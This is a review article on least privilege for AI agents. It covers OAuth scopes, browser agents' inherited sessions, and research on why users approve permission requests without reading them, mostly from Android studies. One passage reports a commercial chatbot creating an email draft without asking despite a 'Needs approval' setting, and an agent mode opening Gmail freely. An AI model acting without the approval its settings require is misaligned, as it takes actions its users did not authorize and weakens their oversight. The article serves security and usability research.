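# Permission fatigue and whether users grant AI agents least privilege in practice

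## What is least privilege for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Engineers have long applied it to operating systems and company networks. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. An agent may read mail, change files or move money, using access that a person gave it. The breadth of that access limits the damage the agent can do if it makes a mistake or is hijacked.

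Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the harm from an accident or error. They also included a principle they called psychological acceptability. Protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their idea of what they are protecting. By that standard, even a very fine-grained permission system fails if its users cannot work it.

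Organizations mostly gave employees access by role, which is coarser than the 1975 ideal. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could reset an employee's access for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as written text, so software could in principle work out a set of permissions when someone assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for more than Saltzer and Schroeder did. It says an agent should have the minimum permissions for its current task, and that those permissions should change as the task does.

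### One OAuth authorization, step by step

Many agents reach a service through its API (application programming interface), the channel it offers to other programs. Users usually grant this access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without the user handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problem OAuth was meant to solve. Users gave apps their passwords, so each app could do whatever the user could, and the only way to shut out one app was to change the password, which shut out all the others.

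Suppose a user asks an assistant to go through their Gmail and list last month's unpaid invoices. The sequence Google describes for its own services would run as follows in this case.

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to a Google page, together with an identifier that the developer obtained from Google beforehand and a list of scopes. A scope is a named unit of access that the API provider defines and an app or agent can request. Here a single scope, for reading mail, would do.
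2. Google signs the user in, if necessary, and shows the consent screen, the page on which the user sees the scopes requested and accepts or refuses them. The assistant never sees the password. Under the rules in Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, an app that requests both mail and calendar access gets a screen on which the user can select one and leave out the other. A request for a single scope, with no sign-in scopes alongside it, is a plain yes or no.
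3. If the user accepts, the assistant receives an access token, in many cases by way of a short-lived code that it exchanges for the token. The token is a string of characters that stands for particular scopes and expires after a time. Google also returns the list of scopes that the user granted, which may be shorter than the list the assistant sent.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every call it makes, and Google checks it every time. With a read-only token a call to fetch a message succeeds and a call to send one fails, whatever the model has decided to do.
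5. When the token expires, the assistant can obtain another with a refresh token, if it has one. The user does not see the consent screen again.

A scope is useful because the provider's servers check it on every call, and neither a confused model nor a malicious email can bypass that check. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, states that tokens are meant to carry fewer privileges than the user has. But OAuth itself defines no scopes, and nothing in the standard stops a provider from offering one that covers a whole account, or an app from requesting it.

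### The agent in a logged-in browser

A browser agent skips this procedure. It reads the current page, picks an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the agent as working within a session, which is the state of the browser, including the cookies that identify its requests as the user's on every site where the user is signed in. *AgentTell* (2026) adds that such an agent keeps the same browser profile throughout a session. An agent given the invoice task could therefore also send and delete mail, and open the user's bank account if the user is still signed in there. Security researchers call this ambient authority, which is access a program has because of where it runs rather than because someone granted it for the task. Before OAuth, an app that held the user's password was in a similar position.

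In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT handled permissions differently in its chat and agent modes. In chat mode, it required the user's explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy. In agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so this behavior may have changed since.

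A browser agent inherits the user's access by default, though the user can limit it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends a separate browser profile that holds only the accounts the task needs. If the task needs only Gmail, this keeps the agent out of the user's bank account, but the agent can still do anything in Gmail that the user can, because the profile limits which sites it can enter and not what it can do there.

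### Grants and approvals

Users make two different decisions about an agent, and people call both "giving permission". A grant is a standing permission that covers future actions until it expires or the user withdraws it, such as the one a user creates by accepting a consent screen. An approval is a yes to one particular action when the agent proposes it, such as sending a specific email to a specific person. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary makes a similar distinction between a "grant" and a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access, which brings in human judgment about whether the access is needed.

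Granting access on a consent screen and approving a single action require different kinds of thought. Someone facing a consent screen has to imagine what an app might do with a category of data over the coming months. An approval concerns a specific action the user can already see, but requests may come dozens of times in an afternoon, in the middle of other work. A careless grant stays in force until it expires or someone remembers to revoke it, while a careless approval allows one action, which may be harmless or impossible to undo. If a study found that people accept nearly every consent screen, it would not follow that they would let an agent email their salary to a stranger. Similarly, the speed at which programmers approve commands doesn't show what access they would grant a mail assistant.

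Requiring approval for an action also doesn't narrow the agent's permissions. An agent with full access to a mailbox still has the power to send email, even if it is set to ask first. Only the agent's own software makes it ask, and that software may not always do so. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, under a setting named "Needs approval". They infer that a model had judged the action acceptable in the user's place, which is known as automatic review. A valid token also doesn't establish that the user wanted a particular action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that systems should authorize each action separately rather than grant broad trust at the outset, though whether users can make those decisions themselves is a separate question.

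When a user answers a prompt about one action with "always allow", that decision becomes a grant for a class of actions. It creates an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets the agent perform those actions without asking again. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found a similar gap between the permission users select on the screen and the broader one that takes effect.

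### Excess access

Excess access is any access that an agent's grant allows but its task does not need. Over-granting means giving an agent any excess access. An all-access grant lets the agent do everything, or nearly everything, that the user could do in the service. A grant can also be too small, in which case it leaves out something the task needs and the task fails. The scopes that Google publishes for Gmail show both problems for the invoice task.

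| Gmail scope | What it allows | Fit with the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | View labels and headers, not message bodies | Too small: the amounts are in the bodies |
| Read-only | View all messages and settings | Excess: every message that is not an invoice |
| Modify | Read, compose and send | Excess: all of the above, and sending mail in the user's name |
| Full mailbox | Read, compose, send and permanently delete | Excess: all of the above, and destroying mail beyond recovery |

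N is harder to determine than G. It depends on the task, not the program. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an add-on that collects details of the user's computer and sends them to an outside address. This is legitimate if the user asked for a report containing those details to be sent to that address, but excessive if the user asked for something else. There may also be no single smallest set of scopes for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the possibility that two sets are each sufficient and neither contains the other. A request such as "sort out my inbox" also leaves unclear what the agent will need.

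Accounts and automated jobs often have far more permissions than they need, even where nobody is clicking through consent screens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to software projects), of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. The vendor's figure probably overstates the excess, because access that goes unused for a while may still be necessary. Even so, technical staff largely control permissions in both cases, so careless consumers cannot be the whole explanation.

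### Four places where narrow access can be lost

The scopes a provider offers limit how narrowly a user can grant access. Gmail has no scope for a single sender or month, so even a careful user cannot restrict the assistant to last month's invoices. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the general point that a scope can permit an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to sending $100 to Bob. An OAuth extension does let a request include such details, but the paper objects that every call would then need its own scope, and the user would be back to confirming each step.

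The developer then chooses which scopes to request. Google's catalog covers 517 APIs and lists, for every method, a set of scopes, any one of which is enough to call it. An app that only reads mail can therefore request a scope that also allows sending it, and all its calls will work. Developers have an incentive to request too much access, because a request that is too narrow causes errors and one that is too broad does not. Google does advise developers to choose the narrowest scope and to request access only when a feature needs it.

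At the consent screen, users may accept without reading, for reasons such as habit or the lack of a real alternative. If the developer requested exactly what the task needs, a user who accepts blindly still grants least privilege. If the developer requested a single broad scope, a careful reader can avoid over-granting only by refusing and going without the app. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of over-granting unless we know what the apps requested.

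Finally, a grant can outlive its task. The invoices take a minute, but a refresh token may keep renewing access for months. Old grants can also widen new ones. Hardt and colleagues let the provider decide whether a new grant covers only what the user has just approved or also the scopes the user approved earlier for the same app. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started without the old folder permissions, but reopened sessions kept them. Cowork had no control of its own for revoking these permissions.

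### A strong and a weak form of the question

The claim that fine-grained scopes shrink in practice to all-access grants can mean two things. In its strong form, the scopes that agents end up with are equal or nearly equal to everything the user could do in the service: G is about the same as U. In its weak form, G remains smaller than U, but scopes have lost most of their benefit. Their benefit is the harm they prevent by withholding access the task does not need. A rough yardstick is the ratio

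r = harm possible through (G minus N) ÷ harm possible through (U minus N),

taken over the whole life of the grant. It is 0 when the grant fits the task exactly and 1 when the grant covers everything. The strong form puts typical grants at or near 1, and the weak form puts them above one half.

Harm is a matter of judgment, so the answer can depend on which harm someone worries about. For the read-only grant in the invoice task, someone who worries about an agent sending or deleting mail will put r near 0. Someone who worries about a leak of private correspondence will put r close to 1, at least if the agent has some way to pass on what it reads, because it can read every message in the mailbox. The strong form is false of this grant under either worry, since the token cannot send or delete anything. The weak form holds under one worry and fails under the other.

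## Why do people approve requests without reading them?

A user who accepts a consent screen without reading it grants whatever the developer requested. Permission fatigue, the usual explanation, is the decline in care that people give to requests as they accumulate, so it doesn't explain why some users never read the first one. Users may also skip reading because of habituation, which is the brain's weaker response to an image it has seen before, or because the request interrupts another task. Others may not understand the request, or may reasonably judge that reading it isn't worth the time. The right remedy depends on the cause. A new design might counter habituation, but it wouldn't help someone who can't understand the text. Most of the experiments used security warnings or app permissions and predate today's agents.

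### Habituation

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. Activity in the visual processing centers fell sharply the second time participants saw a warning, and fell further with later exposures. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues attribute this decline to a mental model that the brain forms at the first exposure and unconsciously compares with later warnings. When a warning seems to match the model, people rely on the model and look less closely at the screen. If they are right, deciding to pay attention will not be enough to prevent habituation.

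To test whether attention to warnings recovers overnight, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 that varied in color, symbol or animation, four times each. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software to separate habituation from tiredness. The average number of eye fixations per viewing fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat between days, but not enough to offset the decline. It fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

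The same team also ran a field experiment, because eye movements don't show what people decide. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had built and passed off as someone else's. A list of permissions appeared before each download. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that wanted to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the instructions warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many risky apps.

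The students saw about five permission lists a day. They rejected 87% of the risky ones at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning with an unchanged design cut the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%, an effect that compounds over the roughly 70 warnings the average student saw.

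Everyone had passed the quiz, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain the decline. The requests didn't become safer either, because the store drew the permissions at random. The researchers also assigned students to the two designs at random, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that an unchanging appearance itself makes students reject less. Rejection still fell by 11 points among students who saw varied warnings. This may be partly because they got bored with a daily chore, or found that nothing bad happened after they accepted a risky app.

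People can also bring habits from elsewhere to a dialog they have never seen. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more a dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory license agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the dialogs, not the users' past exposure to license agreements.

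Habituation can also keep people from noticing that a request has changed. Bravo-Lillo, Schechter and Sleeper (2013) had participants repeatedly answer a dialog in which one field contained nothing useful, then put critical information in that field. Vance and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, report that only 14% noticed the change immediately. Designs that prevented people from clicking through quickly made an informed decision two to three times as likely. For an agent's user, the equivalent would be a long run of harmless requests followed by one that looks the same but names a different recipient.

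### Interruption

People who have seen few requests may still answer carelessly if a request arrives while they are doing something else. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, taught 24 people which browser-extension permissions to treat as malicious, and tested them until they classified every one correctly. The participants then answered permission warnings in an fMRI scanner, with the conditions in random order. They responded against their training 22.9% of the time while holding a seven-digit code in memory, 8.8% of the time just after recalling the code, and 7.4% of the time with no memory task. Showing the warning after the memory task instead of during it removed nearly all the extra errors, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

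Participants had learned the right answer, but the scans suggest they had trouble retrieving it. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region needed for recalling learned facts, was lower when the warning interrupted the memory task. Participants with a larger drop in activity tended to have a larger rise in errors.

Jenkins and colleagues then tested the timing of a real Chrome message, which offered to remove unwanted software, on 856 people who were watching and summarizing a short video. When the message appeared while a page was loading, 22% of people ignored it. At other quiet moments, such as just after the video, 24% to 46% ignored it. During a task, 74% to 87% did, and the rate was highest among people copying a confirmation code. Clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response, so these percentages include only people who did not respond at all. An agent that waits for an answer will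 not proceed when its user ignores the request, so the scanner experiment, which made people choose between accepting and rejecting, is a closer match to an approval prompt.

### Requests that people do not understand

Some users read a request and still cannot tell what it means. Lemos (2015), in *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, reports that researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania redesigned a browser warning to steer people visually toward the safe choice. Many more people made that choice, but relatively few understood the text about the threat or the data at risk. After Google put the new design into Chrome, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

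People can obey a warning without understanding it, which works when one choice is safer for nearly everyone, as leaving a suspicious website usually is. Permission requests seldom have such a choice, because the right response depends on the task, which the designer of a consent screen does not know. The user has to make that judgment, and needs to understand the request to do so.

People also misunderstand what happens when they make no choice. In a field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized the design of cookie banners, the notices that request consent to online tracking. Many users dismissed the banners without choosing, and a survey found substantial confusion about which setting then applied. Researchers have tested whether people understand permissions most directly on Android, where many users could not say what a permission allowed.

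### When reading is not worth the time

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are often behaving rationally. Following the advice takes everyone some effort every day, while the attack harms a few people occasionally. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. Even advice that prevented every attack would waste time overall if it took each user more than 0.98 seconds a day.

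Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. A minimum-wage worker earns that in less than three minutes, so a user who spends longer than that each year checking web addresses loses more than phishing costs the average person. Banks also generally refunded the losses.

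His general rule is that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is below the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. For a permission request, that reduction has two parts, the chance that the request is harmful and the chance that reading would reveal it. Reading therefore pays if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that accepting the request would cause harm, d is the chance that reading it would lead the user to detect the harm and refuse, L is the loss and c is the cost of reading. Loss and cost must be in the same unit, and seconds of the user's time will do.

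Suppose a request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm (p = 0.001), and a user who reads it would catch the problem half the time (d = 0.5). If the harm would take two hours to repair (L = 7,200 seconds), reading the request saves an average of 3.6 seconds of repair time, so a user who needs ten seconds to read it saves time by skipping it. If the harm would take 200 hours to repair (L = 720,000 seconds), reading saves an average of 360 seconds, or six minutes. With these probabilities, a ten-second read saves time on average only if the harm would take more than 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours, to repair.

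The other causes of careless approval also affect this calculation. For a user who cannot understand the request, d is close to zero, and reading is a waste of time however large the loss. Interruption makes reading take more effort and detection less likely. A lack of alternatives also lowers d, because a user who would accept whatever the text contained gains nothing by reading it. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that anyone who wants the software has to accept its license, so the "Don't Accept" button offers no real choice.

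A user has to read a grant only once but has to read every approval request. Reading fifty requests a day at ten seconds each takes more than eight minutes, and the user has to decide whether to read each one before knowing what is in it.

Not reading can be rational, but that doesn't show that people skip requests for that reason. Users rarely know p or L, and they may misjudge both. Herley's estimates also concern average losses that banks mostly covered, whereas nobody can undo a mailbox leak. Some evidence suggests that people respond to effort and stakes. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated a habituation experiment with money at risk and found that both the gain from each click and experiencing a first loss changed how attentive people were. In the cookie experiment, Farronato and colleagues found that placing options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people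 toward whatever was easier to reach. This is consistent with people being sensitive to small amounts of effort, though habit could produce the same behavior.

If prompts often aren't worth the time it takes to read them, developers are presumably showing too many. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) attributes this to developers' incentives. Each false alarm or unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users need for other prompts, but the developer who adds it doesn't bear the consequences. A prompt that looks harmless on its own can therefore make users less careful with another developer's more important one.

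### What an approval rate can prove

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests may be fine to approve. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, someone who catches half of the harmful ones approves 99.5%, and someone who never looks approves 100%. These differences are hard to detect in small samples. Over 100 requests, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones and correctly approving everything. A lower approval rate doesn't show care either, since a person can refuse useful requests without reading them.

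Planted harmful requests provide much better evidence. If researchers know which requests a user should refuse, they can count how many of those the user accepts, whatever the overall approval rate. The app-store experiment did this, and researchers have since planted a harmful command among a coding agent's requests to programmers. Participants must be able to recognize the harm, so the quiz in the app-store experiment was important. They must also believe the harm is real, because people who trust a researcher to protect them may accept requests they would refuse outside the study. More than a third of the app-store requests were risky. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so people have less reason to look for them.

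Researchers can also test whether people become less careful as prompts accumulate. If similar requests arrive in random order and people catch fewer of the harmful ones later on, then the number of requests, or the time spent answering them, has made them less careful. This is evidence of permission fatigue in the strict sense, which a single approval rate can't provide. The users' behavior may still be reasonable, because someone who has seen 200 harmless requests has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

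### How often people heed browser warnings

People don't click through every browser warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, about a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot establish a trustworthy encrypted connection.

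Users bypassed 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that users may have been ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome may have been showing them too many invalid ones. Herley would have favored the second explanation, since he had found no evidence that a certificate error, the usual trigger for such a warning, had ever saved a user from harm. The percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and an approval rate has the same limitation.

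People also consider what they know about a site. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average. They consistently heeded warnings about sites they had not visited before, but their responses were less predictable for familiar sites. Someone who has used a site safely for years has reason to think the risk is low, although an attacker may have compromised the site since.

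These rates should not be applied directly to permission requests. A malware warning usually blocks a single web page, so users lose little by turning back, whereas a consent screen blocks an app they have just decided to use. The rates are also old, and Chrome has since redesigned its SSL warning.

Google (2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before first opening any public site that lacks HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Cyber Security News reports that in a pilot the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, and heavy users fewer than three. These users have much less opportunity to get used to warnings than the students in the app-store experiment, who saw about five a day, but the pilot figures do not show how many people heeded the warnings.

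## What do Android users do when apps ask for access?

Android allows a comparison between two ways of asking for access because Google changed the design in version 6.0. Earlier versions listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Since the change, apps have had to ask for sensitive access while running, one kind at a time, and a user can refuse and still keep the app. The comparison is loose because nobody assigned users to the two designs at random, and the studies of each drew on different people in different years.

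### Lists shown before installation

Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions. In the official store, the last page before installation listed an app's required permissions under broad headings such as "Services that cost you money". In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied how people used this page. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements, then observed and interviewed 25 people in a laboratory study held in a coffee shop.

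In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People often overstate their concern for security, so the researchers also watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud, then asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 people they could classify, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and the other ten (42%) did not know the permissions were there.

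Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. This looks like permission fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed such a list. Of the ten who had never noticed it, two mistook the page for legal terms and so skipped it, much as Böhme and Köpsell would predict.

Few people understood the permissions the researchers showed them. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. The headings also misled people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

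Participants also had trouble working out what an app could *not* do. The researchers asked each of the 25 laboratory participants whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. To answer from the list, a person has to know that sending texts requires a separate permission and notice that the list doesn't include it. A narrow grant therefore gives little reassurance to someone who doesn't know what broader permissions the app could have requested.

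More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have abandoned an installation because of permissions. When the researchers asked 25 interviewees for details, five (20%) could describe a case. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them. Felt and colleagues thought even a small minority of experts might protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles.

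### Requests while the app is running

Android's designers chose a single list of permissions partly because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to say OK to everything. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the list too. They still advised against letting users refuse individual permissions until people understood permissions better, because more choices would complicate the screen without giving users more control.

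Android 6.0 let users decide on permissions individually. Apps still receive low-risk permissions, such as internet access, without asking. For permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as access to contacts or the microphone, the app must ask when it first needs them. The user's answer covers all later uses until they change it in the settings, an approach researchers call ask-on-first-use. The request often follows something the user has just tapped, which suggests a reason for it. A user who refuses loses one feature, whereas before Android 6.0 they had to give up the whole app.

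Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. An app on their phones recorded each permission decision and often asked for the reason straight afterwards. Participants denied 16% of requests, and about half denied at least one. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days. Participants made 36,152 decisions and denied 16.7% of requests, including 30% of those for the microphone and 12% of those for storage.

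That figure is the share of requests that people refused, so it isn't comparable to the 17% of people who looked at the installation list, though the two happen to be close. Neither study included an independent judgment of which requests people should have refused.

In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants attributed 68% of their grants to wanting a feature that required the permission, and only 10% to wanting the prompt to go away (they could pick several reasons). For 41% of denials they said the app shouldn't need the permission, and for 40% they said they expected the app to work without it. These reasons are close to the principle of least privilege, which is to give an app only the access it needs. Some may be rationalizations, since few people like to report that they tapped a button without thinking.

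Participants did not want all the access they had granted. In 10% of cases, they said immediately after granting a permission that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how participants would feel about particular apps having particular data, without revealing that the apps already had access to it. In 29% of cases, participants answered "not at all comfortable". The later question was hypothetical, so disapproving had no consequences, but it also described the data more plainly. For instance, the researchers asked about the photos on the phone, whereas the original request had mentioned storage.

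### Expectation and explanation

Cao and colleagues often asked participants, after they had decided on a request, whether they had expected it. People denied 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not, so they still accepted 73% of the unexpected ones. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for country, type of permission and other factors. Because participants answered after deciding, some may have called a request unexpected to justify refusing it. Even so, the result suggests that many people compare a request with what they think the app is for.

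Explanations appeared to make people much less likely to deny access. Some apps show their own message before the system's request, saying why they want access. People denied 7.1% of requests that followed such a message and 15.4% of the others. This was not an experiment, and apps that show these messages may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Many of these messages also have a "Not Now" button, and when a user taps it, the app may never make the official request. The study's denial rates leave out these refusals, and the researchers found 540 of them in English alone. The 7.1% rate is about 128 denials out of 1,804 requests. Adding 540 to both numbers would raise it to about 28%, well above the rate for requests without an explanation. That figure is probably too high, since one person may have dismissed the same message several times. But it is quite possible that explanations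 mostly moved refusals to an earlier screen.

Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations for permission requests gave an incorrect purpose. If people grant more access when they see a reason, they may do so even when the reason is false.

### Narrower and temporary grants

Android 10 let users allow location access only while an app is in use. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the roughly 11% of participants with that version denied 17% of location requests, compared with 15% on older versions. They limited two thirds of the requests they granted to while the app was in use. The option mainly restricted access that users would previously have granted in full.

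Google's own figures are similar. Its Android Developers Blog (2020) reported that over half of users chose the foreground option. Android Police's *How to give apps only your approximate location on Android 12* (2021) reported that Google had also found that, when given the option, people chose to give less foreground location access about 80% of the time. Evidently, people who rarely read a permission list will grant less access when that option is on the same screen and the app still works with it.

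Participants in the study by Cao and colleagues also said they would have preferred to make 24% of their grants temporary, and were more likely to say this when they felt uneasy about granting access. Android 11 then added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera, with access ending when the user leaves the app. There is less evidence on how often people choose this option. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) looked for one-time grants on 66 phones and found no clear cases, but their software checked permissions only every two hours and would have missed most one-time grants.

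Android 17, released in 2026, reduces the need for broad permissions. Its Contact Picker lets a user share a few chosen contacts with an app, while earlier versions could share only the whole address book, as Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* explains. Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026) adds that Google's store rules will make the picker or Android's sharing menu the main route to contacts and reserve full access for apps that cannot function without it. The Android Developers Blog (2026) describes a location button for one-time needs such as finding a nearby shop. With the picker, users limit an app's access by choosing which contacts to share, and they don't need to understand a permission's name.

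### One answer for every later use

Ask-on-first-use assumes that a person who allows something once would allow it again. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested this assumption on 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, participants answered a phone prompt about whether they would have allowed an app's recent use of sensitive data. They wanted to block 60% of these uses. Their first answer about an app's use of a given permission matched their later answers 84% of the time.

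That refusal rate is much higher than the 16% in the studies of ordinary requests. However, the questions also covered data use in the background, which a person doesn't normally see, and a refusal had no effect on the app. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real consequences in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018). For a week, 37 people used phones with a modified version of Android that enforced their answers. When it blocked a request, it gave the app harmless substitute data where possible, so an app that requested the microphone might receive a recording of whale song.

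These participants denied 24% of requests. For the median participant, ask-on-first-use matched later answers 80% of the time, and two thirds of its errors gave an app data that the person wanted to withhold. Nearly a third did not know that an answer carried over to future uses. Many thought it applied to only one request or session.

Asking users every time would have been unworkable because apps requested sensitive data about once every four seconds, so the researchers trained a model to predict each person's answers. Its predictions were based on the app requesting the data, the type of data, the app on the screen, and whether the requesting app was visible to the user. The model started from other people's decisions and adapted to each user after 12 prompts.

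| Method | Agreement in the first study | Agreement in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| One decision at installation | 25% | Not tested |
| Ask on first use | 84% | 80% |
| Context-aware model running on the phone | Not tested | 90% |
| Context-aware model running offline on the collected data | 97% | 95% |

The 95% in the 2018 study thus comes from a retrospective analysis. The model that controlled the phones reached 90% on the 31 participants whose phones were unaffected by a software fault. The researchers attribute the gap to how they set up the phone version, and expect that a better version could close it.

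Overall agreement also overstates how well every method works, because people allow most requests. A phone that allowed everything would have agreed with the participants in 2018 about 76% of the time. Predicting refusals matters more for least privilege. Wijesekera and colleagues measured this with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more refusals and predicts fewer false ones. Ask-on-first-use scored 0.45 on refusals, the model on the phone 0.50 and the offline model 0.51. The models had a larger lead in predicting what people would allow (0.83 and 0.89, against 0.73 for ask-on-first-use), so most of their advantage came from avoiding needless blocks.

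*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* gives one reason why a user's first answer is a poor guide to later ones. People who saw an app use data in response to something they did were no more likely to expect it to use the same data later in the background. They were more likely to expect background use when the app asked for access at launch. Asking at the moment of need therefore makes the immediate purpose clearer, but users may not realize how long the grant will last.

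### Forgotten and expanding permissions

In spring 2022, Prange and colleagues monitored the phones of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks to study what happens to permissions after people grant them. On average, each phone had 99 apps and about 280 granted permissions. When the researchers asked whether an app had a permission that it did have, participants correctly said yes 49% of the time, wrongly said no 21% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know.

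More than half of the permissions that apps had asked for in some form, 40,175 of 77,079, were switched off at the start. Users can't have turned down that many if they refused requests at anything like the usual rate, so apps had probably listed many of them for features nobody had opened and had never shown a request. In that case the design limited access without any decision by the user.

Participants' phones also recorded 1,802 withdrawn permissions in the two weeks. The most common reason people gave, ahead of privacy, was that they didn't need the feature. They often changed several permissions at once. The total is higher than one would expect from people who rarely think about permissions, and the study may have prompted some of the withdrawals, since it asked participants about permissions daily and sent them to the settings page halfway through. In another group that tested the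 privacy tool *PrivacyAssist* (2026), only 19.2% said they regularly checked app permissions.

Android 11 introduced automatic reset for people who never check their apps' permissions. If someone doesn't open an app for a few months, the system withdraws the permissions they granted it, and the app has to ask again. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend this to phones running Android 6 to 10. The reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. Some company-managed apps are exempt, and a developer can ask the user to turn the reset off for an app that works mainly in the background.

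Automatic reset probably accounted for few of the withdrawals that Prange and colleagues saw. On the newer phones, only 32 of 808 withdrawals involved an app that had gone unused throughout the study. But two weeks is a short time to observe a rule that works over months, and the monitoring software skipped apps with no recorded use.

Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has allowed an app one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without asking. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) give the example of a security app that can read text messages to pick up login codes and later gains permission to send messages. They examined multiple versions of 2.2 million apps, and in 17% of the apps a later version added a permission from a group the app was already using. Tests on phones confirmed that Android 16 still grants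 these additions without asking.

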